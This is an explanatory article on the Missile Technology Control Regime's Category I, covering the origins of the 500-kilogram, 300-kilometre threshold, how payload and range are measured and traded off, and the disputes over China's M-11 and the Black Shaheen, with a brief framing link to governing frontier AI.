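# The Missile Technology Control Regime's Category I: the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold and what it teaches about reserving frontier AI

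## What is Category I, and what does it cover?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 states, known as partners, that coordinate their export controls on missiles and missile technology. They work from a single list of equipment, software and know-how, divided into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems and the related production facilities, software and technology. Partners have agreed to refuse almost every export of a Category I item. Category II covers the rest of the list, and governments decide on those exports case by case.

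Category I's 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold separates the rocket technology that the regime's member governments most want to contain from the technology they are more willing to trade. Proposals to reserve the most capable artificial intelligence for one international body would need a similar threshold, and governments have nearly forty years of experience with this one.

### A political understanding among exporters

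The regime began as a project of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States opened formal talks on missile proliferation in 1983, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Canada and Japan joined later, and the seven reached an interim agreement in 1985. The White House (1987) announced the policy on 16 April 1987, naming missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons as its target. It also gave a commercial reason for acting together, which was that under common guidelines and a common list, no country would gain or lose sales through its restraint. Partners later widened the aim, so the regime now concerns the delivery of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, together known as weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

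The MTCR had grown from seven members to 25 by the end of 1993, according to the joining dates it publishes. Russia, Brazil and South Africa joined in 1995, South Korea in 2001, and India, the newest member, in 2016. Five of the nine states with nuclear weapons are members: France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not, although China has agreed to follow the regime's rules and has applied to join, and Israel follows them. Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia are formal "adherents", which means they apply the rules without being members.

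The regime's partners make every decision by consensus, including whether to admit a new partner. Italy blocked India's application in October 2015, and India joined the following June only after a deal with Italy, as NTI reports.

The MTCR is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It has no inspectors and no procedure for verifying compliance, and governments raise questions about a partner's conduct bilaterally. It also has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry circulates the papers, embassy staff meet in Paris every month, and the partners hold a plenary once a year.

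Each government, rather than the group, decides on individual exports. As the MTCR explains, governments apply the common rules at their own discretion and under their own law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies to its own government for a licence. Any legal force the rules have comes from domestic legislation or, in Europe, from EU law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), part of a regulation that binds every EU member state directly, implements the MTCR's controls along with those of several other regimes. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks the entries that come from the MTCR with the letter M. The United States also has a sanctions law.

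To limit competition between sellers, a partner must by custom consult any other partner that has refused an export and reported the refusal before approving the same export itself. The rules treat sales to partners the same as sales to anyone else, and the MTCR states that no partner is entitled to another's technology.

Governments apply the rules at their own discretion, so they can read the same text differently. The United States reinterpreted the rules in July 2020 without any change to the text of Category I. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020), it chose to treat selected Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, partly to sell more of them.

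### Two documents, two categories

The regime is based on two texts. The first, the Guidelines, is an eight-paragraph policy statement that sets out the regime's purpose, the factors officials should weigh and the assurances a buyer's government must give. The Guidelines govern transfers, meaning exports to any destination outside the supplying government's jurisdiction or control, so they do not limit what a partner builds for its own forces.

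The Annex is the MTCR's technical list. The latest version, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), is dated 14 March 2024. Its only change concerned maraging steel, a high-strength alloy, so the wording of Category I is older. The EU still drew on the March 2024 text when it updated its own list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

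The Annex has twenty numbered items, three of them left empty for future use. Items 1 and 2 are Category I, and the others are Category II. Each item covers equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology, in that order. "Technology" here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, and it includes blueprints and training.

The MTCR's Guidelines prescribe "a strong presumption to deny" Category I transfers, which a government may set aside only on rare occasions and under strict conditions. They prohibit transfers of Category I production facilities without exception "until further notice", the only absolute prohibition in the regime. Governments have more discretion over Category II items, but the same strong presumption applies if they judge that the buyer intends the item for WMD delivery.

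Category II is much longer than Category I. It includes complete missiles that fall short of the Category I threshold, as well as propellant chemicals, gyroscopes, wind tunnels and radar-absorbing coatings. Many of its entries have ordinary civil uses. One entry, which can apply to crop-dusting drones, covers a drone of any range that can navigate by itself, or that an operator can fly beyond direct sight, if it carries a spraying system with a capacity above 20 litres.

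### Item 1: complete rockets and drones

Item 1 has two main entries, one for rockets and one for uncrewed aircraft. Both apply only to vehicles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. This threshold is based on a judgement about how much a simple nuclear weapon weighs and how far it would have to travel.

The rocket entry includes ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles (the rockets that put satellites into orbit) and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere and fall back. According to the US Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017), an illustrated guide for export officials with no official standing within the regime, a rocket of this class is typically at least 8 metres long and 0.8 metres across, and weighs at least 5,000 kilograms when fully loaded with propellant.

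The second entry covers cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones, which the Annex groups together as unmanned aerial vehicles. A cruise missile flies inside the atmosphere on wings or other lifting surfaces and does not return, whereas a drone in the everyday sense is reusable. According to the handbook, the largest reusable drones in this class operate at around 20,000 metres for a day or two at a time and weigh between 2,500 and 12,500 kilograms at take-off.

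Category I excludes crewed aircraft, because the Guidelines concern delivery systems "other than manned aircraft". A bomber with a pilot aboard is therefore not a Category I item, whatever its payload or range. But a crewed aircraft converted to fly by itself counts as a drone under Item 1 if it meets the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre thresholds, and Item 1 also lists the software for the conversion.

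Besides the vehicles, Item 1 covers the production facilities specially designed for them, the software that runs those facilities, and the flight software that coordinates a vehicle's subsystems. A production facility is an installation built around equipment such as the jigs and fixtures that align a missile's sections during assembly. Item 1 also covers the technology for all of these, so an engineer who teaches a foreign team to build a Category I rocket may be making a Category I transfer without shipping anything. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

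### Item 2: the major subsystems

A buyer who could not get a whole missile might try to collect one in pieces. Item 2 addresses this by listing the large building blocks of the systems in Item 1:

- individual rocket stages;
- re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, with their heat shields and electronics;
- rocket motors and engines above a set size;
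- guidance sets, which work out where the missile is and send steering commands;
- thrust vector controls, which steer a rocket by turning its exhaust;
- the mechanisms that keep a warhead safe, then arm and fire it.

Two of these have numerical thresholds of their own. Motors and engines fall into Category I if their total impulse, roughly thrust multiplied by burning time, is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. A solid-fuel motor that produces 110 kilonewtons of thrust for ten seconds just reaches that threshold. Motors between 841,000 and 1.1 million newton-seconds fall into Category II.

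A guidance set falls under Category I if it can achieve an accuracy of 3.33 per cent of range or better. The MTCR gives the example of a "circular error probable" of 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres, which means that half of the payloads land within 10 kilometres of the target. This standard is loose enough to cover the guidance sets of fairly inaccurate missiles.

The Annex makes exceptions for peaceful or short-range versions of several subsystems. A government may treat these versions as Category II if the export comes with statements about end use and limits on quantity. The exceptions cover re-entry vehicles designed for non-weapon payloads, guidance sets designed for crewed aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 kilometres, steering systems and warhead mechanisms designed for systems outside Item 1, and small engines that adjust a satellite's orbit. Complete stages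 and large solid-fuel motors have no such exception.

### The containment rule

A supplier could otherwise avoid the controls by building a listed subsystem into a harmless product and exporting the whole. Under the Guidelines, any system that includes a Category I item also counts as Category I, except when the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". This rule was already in the US Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the fact sheet released with the original announcement.

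A research rocket that lifts only 150 kilograms, far below the threshold in Item 1, can still be a Category I item because of its motor. If it flies on a solid-fuel motor of 1.2 million newton-seconds that could also be used in a larger missile, the motor is a Category I subsystem and brings the whole rocket into Category I. The exception does not apply, because a buyer could unbolt the motor and use it elsewhere, or take it apart and copy it. To qualify for it, an exporter would have to show that the buyer could neither remove the motor nor copy it. This is hard to show for most hardware, since a competent workshop can learn a good deal from an object it owns.

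Under the rule, a rocket's category depends on what the rocket contains as well as on its payload and range.

### What "capable of" means

What Item 1 covers depends largely on the words "capable of". The MTCR's Annex uses this phrase, along with "usable in" and similar ones, to describe an item that is suitable for a particular purpose, even if nobody configured, modified or specified it for that purpose. For example, any memory circuit built to military specification is "capable of" operation in a guidance system, even if it is never used in one.

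The regime also uses two stricter phrases. "Designed or modified" describes equipment that development has made fit for a particular application, even if it can do other things too. "Specially designed" is narrower and applies only to equipment with no other function or use. The broader test of capability applies to complete rockets and drones, and Item 2 likewise covers subsystems "usable in" them. Production facilities are covered only if they are "specially designed", so a general-purpose machine tool that could make missile parts is not a Category I item, though some machine tools appear in Category II.

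A complete system's category depends on what it can do, not on how it is marketed or what the customer plans to do with it. The US Government's handbook warns that a missile's inherent capability "may differ significantly from manufacturers' specifications or intended operational concept", and that an operator can trade payload for range or range for payload. The current Guidelines add that restraint applies to Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose", a phrase absent from the 1987 text. This is practical because a buyer can change its plans after the goods arrive and still have the same capability. The rule therefore also restricts honest civilian customers, especially those who want to launch satellites.

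Purpose does matter for the exceptions in Item 2, which depend on what a subsystem's makers designed it for and on the buyer's assurances about how it will be used. These exceptions cover only certain subsystems, not the complete rockets and drones in Item 1.

### Three cases

A rocket advertised as carrying a payload of 300 kilograms to low orbit may still fall under Category I. Reaching orbit takes far more speed than a flight of 300 kilometres, so the same rocket could probably carry much more over the shorter distance. The handbook gives a similar example, a launcher specified for satellites under 500 kilograms that might send more than 500 kilograms beyond 300 kilometres. If engineering analysis confirms that capability, the launcher is Category I, even if the company's intentions are peaceful.

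A cruise missile that carries 200 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres belongs in Category II if its airframe cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, however the operator divides the weight between fuel and warhead, and if it contains no Category I subsystem. It falls under Item 19, which covers complete rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and sets no minimum payload. The satellite launcher therefore faces a stricter rule than this missile, even though only the missile is a weapon.

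An artillery rocket that carries 90 kilograms for 80 kilometres, and could not reach 300 kilometres with any load, is in neither category as a complete system, provided it contains no Category I item. Some of its components may still be listed in Category II. The exporter may also need a licence, because since 2003 the Guidelines have required partners to maintain "catch-all" controls. These require a licence even for an unlisted item once the authorities have warned the exporter that the buyer may want it for WMD delivery.

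## Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres?

Both numbers come from a meeting at the Pentagon on 3 June 1983. American officials wanted to describe the smallest missile that could usefully deliver a new nuclear state's first warheads, and they settled on one that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The policy changed a good deal over the next four years as the United States negotiated it with six other governments, but the two figures stayed the same.

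### From missile tests to a presidential directive

The United States helped India, Brazil and Pakistan with their rocket programmes in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that argues for looser controls. Four events made such help look unwise: South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested its own satellite launcher in July 1980, and a West German company tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, identifies these as the main causes of American concern.

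Foreign rocket programmes worried Washington because of nuclear weapons. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, names Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India as the countries whose rocket work caused the most concern, and each also had a civilian nuclear programme and a suspected military one. All five depended on parts and know-how from a few industrialised countries. In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could acquire American missile technology one component at a time, through ordinary commercial licences.

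On 30 November 1982, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 70 (NSDD-70), titled *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy*. It defined a missile as nuclear-capable if the missile already had the equipment to deliver a nuclear warhead or could reasonably be modified to carry one "a significant distance, i.e., beyond an immediate tactical area". The directive prohibited exports that would help a foreign country's strategic missile programme, although the president could exempt friendly countries case by case. It also directed officials to seek the cooperation of other supplier nations.

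NSDD-70 gave no figures for weight, distance or accuracy. Export officials could hardly have decided licence applications on the basis of "a significant distance", so a policy shared between governments needed measurable limits.

### The working group

Richard Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a first-hand history of the negotiation, is the fullest account of what happened next. Speier joined the Pentagon in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and worked on the missile regime for ten years. Vann Van Diepen, who led the American government's work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, warns in a foreword that the history reflects its author's own perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". That is a reason for caution about who won which argument in Washington, but less so about where the numbers came from.

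According to Speier's description of the June 1983 meeting, reproduced by CSIS, the working group tentatively defined a nuclear-capable missile as one with a payload of at least 500 kilograms, a range of at least 300 kilometres, and a circular error probable of 10 kilometres at full range.

The payload figure came from the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had a group that studied nuclear proliferation. A member of that group estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a country of concern was likely to develop in the "medium-term future" would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms.

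To set the range, the officials looked at Korea, the smallest theatre to which they expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A military planner there would want to keep the launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and to reach targets well beyond it. The shortest range that seemed likely to interest such a planner was about 300 kilometres.

The accuracy figure came from the effects of a 20-kiloton weapon, a typical yield for an early design. Against a spread-out city, an error would significantly reduce the damage only if it was about 10 kilometres or more.

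The group suggested banning exports of complete missiles of this kind, whole factories for making them, and possibly their major subsystems. A country that wanted such a missile would then have to build it from smaller pieces. *Complementary or Competitive?*, a 2004 speech by Speier, explains that this is difficult because a missile can have hundreds of thousands of components, which must all work the first time despite extreme heat, vibration and changes of pressure. Suppliers can therefore delay a programme without blocking every part.

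### Testing the argument

The reasoning behind the threshold has four steps:

1. The missiles most worth stopping are those that could carry a first-generation nuclear warhead.
2. Such a warhead weighs at least about 500 kilograms.
3. The shortest useful nuclear strike covers about 300 kilometres.
4. A missile that falls short on either count matters less, so governments can be more lenient about exporting it.

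Governments deliberately focused on nuclear warheads when they chose the figures. In June 1991, a member of the British Parliament asked about lowering them. The minister Douglas Hogg replied that governments had set them to combat the spread of nuclear delivery systems and would need to look carefully at any change (Hansard, 1991). But chemical and biological warheads can weigh much less than 500 kilograms, and missiles well below the threshold can deliver them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several of its missiles. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), this discovery led the partners to extend the rules to smaller missiles in 1993, though they kept the two numbers.

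A country can also deliver a nuclear bomb by aeroplane. Bowen reports that an American official gave two reasons in 1987 for leaving crewed aircraft out of the regime: missiles offered far more speed and surprise, and the aircraft trade, with annual sales in the tens of billions of dollars, was too large and too old to control. The second reason has nothing to do with how dangerous aircraft are; the negotiators covered the delivery systems they thought they could still contain.

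The 500-kilogram figure is less cautious than it looks. Livermore's estimate started at 450 kilograms, so by the working group's own evidence a new nuclear state might build a warhead light enough for a missile below the threshold. The estimate also covered only the medium term. Canada's official explanation in 1987, which Ozga summarises, was that emerging nuclear states would probably start with relatively heavy and crude weapons. Designers can make later warheads lighter, as the established nuclear powers did, so the payload limit offers less protection as a weapons programme matures.

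A lower limit would have dealt with some of this. In May 1989 the Soviet deputy foreign minister Viktor Karpov favoured 200 kilograms and 150 kilometres, according to Ozga. But a lower limit also covers more weapons that governments have good reasons to sell. Speier argues in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* that some missiles below the threshold, such as anti-tank and air-defence missiles, often stabilise a region because they help defenders resist attack.

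The 300-kilometre figure is the weakest of the estimates, even for Korea. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the demilitarised zone, so a launcher 100 kilometres inside North Korea could hit it with half that range. Three hundred kilometres is closer to the range a planner would want, for safe launch sites and a wide choice of targets, than to the minimum useful range. In 1979 the United States had already limited South Korea's missiles to a shorter range, 180 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, as CSIS notes.

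Later writers disagree about where the 300 kilometres came from. Bowen takes the compact theatre to be mainly the Middle East. In *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021), Alberque and Wright say the figure was the range of the Scud, a Soviet short-range ballistic missile then considered the technological threshold for carrying a nuclear warhead. They also link the regime to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union decided to conclude after their 1986 Reykjavik summit.

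Speier's version is more convincing because it comes from a participant and describes a particular meeting. According to NTI, the interim agreement of 1985 already used both figures, so the Reykjavik summit came too late to have influenced the number. The Scud may still have made 300 kilometres look sensible to the officials who chose it. Canada also gave a practical reason in 1987, saying that 300 kilometres was a convenient and achievable figure on which to base international controls.

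The last step, that a missile below either figure matters less, assumes that it will stay there. A buyer may be able to move a missile across the line by reducing its payload to gain range, or the reverse. The step also treats two rough estimates as if they were exact. The top of Livermore's range of weights was more than twice the bottom, and the officials chose the distance by looking at the Korean theatre. Speier defended the exact figures in his 2004 speech by arguing that governments needed "a clear engineering definition" to coordinate their decisions, which would make the line's precise location less important than whether every government can identify it.

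### What became of the accuracy criterion

The final definition of a Category I rocket or drone has no accuracy requirement, but the Annex's accuracy standard for guidance sets still uses the working group's figure. The negotiators seem to have moved the criterion from the missile to the component that makes it accurate.

We can only infer their reasons, but the change makes sense. If complete rockets had to meet an accuracy test to be controlled, a supplier could have freely exported a large rocket with poor guidance or, like many sounding rockets, none. The buyer could then have fitted a better guidance set. Payload and range are harder to change after a sale because they depend on the engines, the structure and the amount of propellant. Engineers can also estimate them from a rocket's dimensions, but would need test flights or details of the electronics to judge its accuracy.

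### What the seven governments settled

The United States first approached the United Kingdom, in late 1982 or early 1983, and the other five governments joined soon afterwards. Ozga dates the first meeting of all seven to June 1983, the same month as the Pentagon working group. The governments negotiated in secret, and the hardest questions were what legal form the agreement should take and how to treat space rockets.

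In *MTCR* (2018), a personal blog post, a former State Department officer who worked on the early consultations recalls the argument over the regime's legal form. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of the issue, wanted a strict treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. The other G7 governments feared that a second such treaty would offend developing countries that already considered the first one discriminatory. They were more open to an informal group of suppliers. They were also tired of American pressure in COCOM, the committee through which Western governments controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, and did not want another forum for it.

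The officer was writing three decades later and misremembers the agreement as coming after Reagan left office. But Speier, who argued the Pentagon's side, confirms that the negotiators considered the features of a treaty and rejected them. His explanation is more technical. Many components can go into either a harmless missile or a dangerous one, so officials needed more room for judgement than a treaty would allow. The founders also did not want to create another bureaucracy as large as COCOM. The Pentagon doubted that some of the other governments could enforce strict controls, but the final agreement left enforcement to each of them.

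The United States insisted that space launchers be controlled as strictly as ballistic missiles. European countries were building launchers together through the European Space Agency, shipping parts around the continent and sending the finished rockets to a launch site in South America. They worried that missile controls would slow this work. Persuading all the governments to agree took about a year and a half. In return, the Guidelines included a promise not to impede space programmes or international cooperation in space, as long as these could not contribute to the delivery of nuclear weapons. The rules also allowed for existing arrangements among the members, including the American supply of submarine-launched missiles to the United Kingdom.

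The seven governments reached a consensus in March 1985 and agreed to apply the restrictions before announcing them. According to Ozga, France held up the announcement while it sought American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga. The treaty created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France tested its nuclear weapons. When the announcement came in April 1987, France, Italy and West Germany issued no formal statements about their own participation. CSIS attributes the quiet launch partly to lukewarm commitment among governments that might have preferred to sell more missiles.

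The seven gave up few existing sales of complete missiles under the agreement. In 1987 the Scud was the only widespread ballistic missile above the threshold, CSIS notes, and the main exporter was the Soviet Union. Bowen gives the range of the common Scud-B as 280 kilometres, slightly under the threshold, but its usual warhead weighs nearly a tonne, and it could fly further with a 500-kilogram one.

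The Soviet Union did not take part in the talks. American officials said they wanted to begin with their closest allies, but Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, because it earned money and influence from its missile exports. The seven governments could not stop the Soviet Union from selling Scuds, but they could withhold the engines, guidance sets and factories that other countries needed to build their own missiles.

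## How are payload and range measured, and what if one is traded for the other?

A missile's category can depend on which payload officials consider, as the Scud-B shows. Every missile can fly many combinations of payload and range, and its maker chooses which one to advertise. Officials therefore need to know which combination to measure, and how.

The regime's partners did not specifically define "payload" and "range" until 2002, fifteen years after the regime began, according to Gormley and Speier (2003), in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*. By then the United States had argued about how to measure them with China, over a ballistic missile, and with France, over a cruise missile.

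### Range

The MTCR's Annex defines range as the maximum distance that a rocket or drone "is capable of travelling in the mode of stable flight". Officials project the flight path onto the Earth's surface, so they count the ground a rocket covers and ignore the height it climbs to. Four technical notes fix the conditions:

1. The vehicle carries a full load of fuel or propellant, and the figure reflects the most its design can do.
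2. External limits do not count. These include operational restrictions and the reach of telemetry or data links.
3. A rocket flies whichever trajectory takes it furthest, in a standard atmosphere with no wind.
4. A drone or cruise missile flies one way only, at its most fuel-efficient speed and height, in the same windless atmosphere.

The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes the "standard atmosphere", a reference model of air pressure and temperature at each height. Using it stops two governments from calculating different ranges for the same missile because one of them assumed a tailwind.

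The notes matter most for drones. A reconnaissance drone that flies 160 kilometres out and 160 kilometres home has a range of at least 320 kilometres, because the regime measures range one way, in case an operator doesn't plan to recover the drone. A radio link that reaches only 200 kilometres doesn't reduce that range, since a buyer could install a better link or program the route in advance. A maker's promise that customers will fly the drone only short distances doesn't reduce it either, but a smaller fuel tank does, because it changes the design.

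### Payload

Payload is the total mass a vehicle can carry or deliver "that is not used to maintain flight". It therefore includes a warhead but excludes engines, fuel and wings. The Annex deals with less clear-cut items, such as brackets, fuses, decoys and parachutes, in a separate list for each type of vehicle.

| Vehicle | What counts as payload |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle separates | The re-entry vehicles, with their own guidance and countermeasures; munitions; removable supports and release mechanisms; arming and firing devices; decoys and jammers that separate; the final "bus" that releases the warheads, except for parts the other stages need |
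| Ballistic missile that stays in one piece | Munitions; removable supports and release mechanisms; arming and firing devices; removable countermeasures |
| Space launch vehicle | Satellites and other spacecraft; the adapters that hold them, including any small motors that move them to their final orbit |
| Sounding rocket | Scientific and data equipment; removable recovery gear, such as parachutes |
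| Cruise missile | Munitions; removable supports and release mechanisms; arming and firing devices; removable countermeasures; removable equipment that alters the missile's radar or heat signature |
| Other drones | Everything on the cruise missile list, plus mission equipment such as sensors, with its removable supports, and removable recovery gear |

Payload is usually more than the weight of the warhead. A cruise missile with a 450-kilogram warhead could have a payload of 500 kilograms once officials count the mountings and the firing mechanism.

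Most of the lists depend on whether someone can remove a part "without violating the structural integrity of the vehicle". The Annex gives no reason for this test, but the obvious one is that if a buyer can take out a 60-kilogram jammer and the missile still holds together, that weight can be used for something else.

The definition of payload in the lists also differs between similar missiles. The protective shell around the warhead counts as payload on a missile that releases its re-entry vehicle, but the nose of a missile that stays in one piece counts as part of the missile. Two missiles could therefore carry the same bomb the same distance but have payloads that differ by the weight of the shell.

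### The trade-off instruction

Governments reviewing an export "will take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload, according to the introduction to the MTCR's Annex. This applies to the complete rockets and drones in Items 1 and 19, and to any listed equipment, material, software or technology that a buyer might use in them. An official who licenses a rocket part therefore has to consider what the finished rocket could do with a different payload.

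The Annex does not say how to calculate the trade-off between payload and range. The US Government's handbook adds only that an operator might make the trade by changing the amount of propellant on board "or via other modifications".

### A worked example

A notional rocket shows how much the choice of load matters. The sums here are a classroom simplification and describe no real missile. Let D be the mass of the empty rocket, F the mass of its fuel and P its payload, all in kilograms. When the fuel runs out, the rocket's speed in metres per second is

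v = 2256 × ln((D + F + P) ÷ (D + P)) − 650

and its range in metres is

range = v² ÷ 9.81

The first line is the standard rocket equation, with 650 subtracted as a rough allowance for the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. The exhaust speed is 2256 metres per second, "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the fraction is the ratio of the rocket's mass at launch to its mass once the fuel is gone. The second line gives the distance a projectile travels over flat ground when launched at 45 degrees without air resistance, where 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity.

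Suppose a rocket weighs 900 kilograms empty and holds 3,000 kilograms of fuel. With a 500-kilogram payload, it weighs 4,400 kilograms at launch and 1,400 when the fuel runs out, a ratio of 3.14. The formula gives a speed of 1,933 metres per second and a range of 381 kilometres. The table repeats the calculation for other payloads, and for a smaller rocket with the same empty mass but only 2,400 kilograms of fuel.

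| Payload | Range of the larger rocket (3,000 kg of fuel) | Range of the smaller rocket (2,400 kg of fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 548 km | 392 km |
| 300 kg | 483 km | 341 km |
| 500 kg | 381 km | 262 km |
| 800 kg | 276 km | 182 km |

The larger rocket is in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms for 381 kilometres. Its category would not change if its maker accurately advertised it as carrying 800 kilograms for 276 kilometres, which is below the 300-kilometre threshold, or 300 kilograms for 483 kilometres, which is below the 500-kilogram threshold.

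On payload and range, the smaller rocket is in Category II, because it can carry 500 kilograms only 262 kilometres. It might still look more worrying than the larger rocket in a brochure, because it can fly 392 kilometres with 200 kilograms on board, while the larger rocket's maker might admit to a range of only 276 kilometres.

The practical rule is to calculate how far a missile can carry 500 kilograms, ignoring the payload and range its maker declares. This one calculation is enough because extra payload always shortens the range, so a rocket that cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres cannot carry 600 that far either. An official could equally calculate how much a rocket can carry for exactly 300 kilometres, which is about 720 kilograms for the larger rocket and about 395 for the smaller one.

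The formula assumes that any payload will fit, but a real missile may lack the space or strength to carry 500 kilograms. Officials checking a foreign missile also have to estimate its fuel, and a small error can change its category. An analyst who estimated the smaller rocket's fuel at 2,600 kilograms, 8 per cent too high, would calculate a range of 301 kilometres and place the rocket in Category I.

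The containment rule could still bring the smaller rocket into Category I because of its motor. Fuel mass multiplied by exhaust speed gives a total impulse of about 5.4 million newton-seconds, nearly five times the level at which a motor becomes a Category I subsystem. The public disputes described below were mostly about payload and range.

### The M-11 and "inherent capability"

China's M-11 ballistic missile had almost the same range and payload as the larger rocket with its heaviest load. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, gives its reported range as 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, and adds that China designed and built it mainly for export. China argued that the missile fell outside the regime's limits because its range was under 300 kilometres. The United States replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 kilometres if its payload were reduced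 to 500 kilograms.

The argument mattered because Pakistan was buying Chinese missiles. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on China over the transfers. China was not a partner in the regime, but that November it told Secretary of State James Baker that it would abide by the rules, and it confirmed this in writing in February 1992. Baker told reporters in Beijing that the commitment would cover the M-11. Wolfsthal points out that the Chinese never said so themselves, though they knew how the Americans interpreted the rules.

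American officials spent months debating what Pakistan had received in late 1992. In August 1993 the Clinton administration concluded that China had shipped M-11 equipment and technology, but not necessarily complete missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. In a second round of sanctions, it barred sales of American missile technology to ten Chinese firms and to Pakistan's defence ministry for two years. China denied breaking the rules and refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed a sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

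On 4 October 1994, Secretary of State Warren Christopher and the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, signed a joint statement in which China promised that, once the United States lifted the sanctions, it would export no ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a fact sheet released the same day, explains that a missile counted if it could generate enough energy to deliver 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, whatever combination of payload and range its maker had demonstrated or advertised. This is the rule from the worked example, and China had not accepted it before. The promise was also stricter than the regime's own text, under which partners only presume that they will refuse such exports.

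Although China accepted inherent capability as the method of calculation, no Chinese official mentioned the M-11 by name or admitted that this method put it over the threshold. Wolfsthal reports that US officials worried in private about the omission.

The new promise also concerned complete missiles, while the American sanctions of 1991 and 1993 were both for Category II parts for the M-11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The 1994 statement addressed such parts only through a general reaffirmation of the regime's guidelines and a plan for more talks, so it did little to settle the wider argument about Chinese help for Pakistan's missile programme.

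American officials also described inherent capability in two ways. The fact sheet based it on how much energy the missile can generate, which engineers can calculate for an existing design. *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that Christopher described it more broadly at the signing, saying the regime covered any missile that someone could adapt to meet the threshold "through modification".

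These can lead to different results. The smaller rocket in the worked example cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres as built, so it passes the energy test. It would fail with a slightly larger fuel tank. If officials count every possible modification, almost any missile near the threshold belongs in Category I, and they need a way to decide when a modified missile has become a new one, which the Annex does not supply. The energy test is easier to apply consistently, but it gives a buyer with good engineers more room to modify a missile past the threshold.

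### The Black Shaheen

Payload and range are harder to measure for cruise missiles than for ballistic missiles. A cruise missile stays in the atmosphere for its whole flight, so its range also depends on its altitude and speed, and designers can often trade warhead weight for fuel. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, said this flexibility made it difficult for governments to agree on how to calculate a cruise missile's capabilities. It gave the example of the Black Shaheen, which partners had by then been arguing about for four years.

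The Black Shaheen is an export version of an Anglo-French cruise missile that Britain calls Storm Shadow and France calls SCALP. Combat aircraft launch it against ground targets. France offered it to the United Arab Emirates in the 1990s, and Barrie, a trade journalist, reported unease among the partners while the deal was still a proposal. Accounts of the dates differ. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* says the Emirates ordered 600 missiles in 1997, while Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a blog post by the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis, says France announced the sale in 1998.

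The United States objected that the missile was in Category I and that France and Britain should therefore have presumed against selling it. The two governments had reportedly calculated its range at sea level, where thicker air makes a jet-powered missile burn more fuel per kilometre, so the calculated range is shorter. A sea-level figure makes some sense for a cruise missile, since many often fly low to stay under radar, but Arms Control Wonk says this one flies higher, where it uses less fuel.

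Published figures for the Black Shaheen differ. Times Aerospace says the missile's makers cut its range to 290 kilometres and certified its payload at less than 500 kilograms to meet the regime's limits. The US Air Force's intelligence centre listed a range of more than 250 miles, about 400 kilometres. Both could be right if the lower figure is for flight at sea level and the higher one is for flight at the most efficient altitude. The makers probably also reduced the missile's capability, since Arms Control Wonk mentions reports of a smaller fuel load and the standard Storm Shadow can fly about 500 kilometres.

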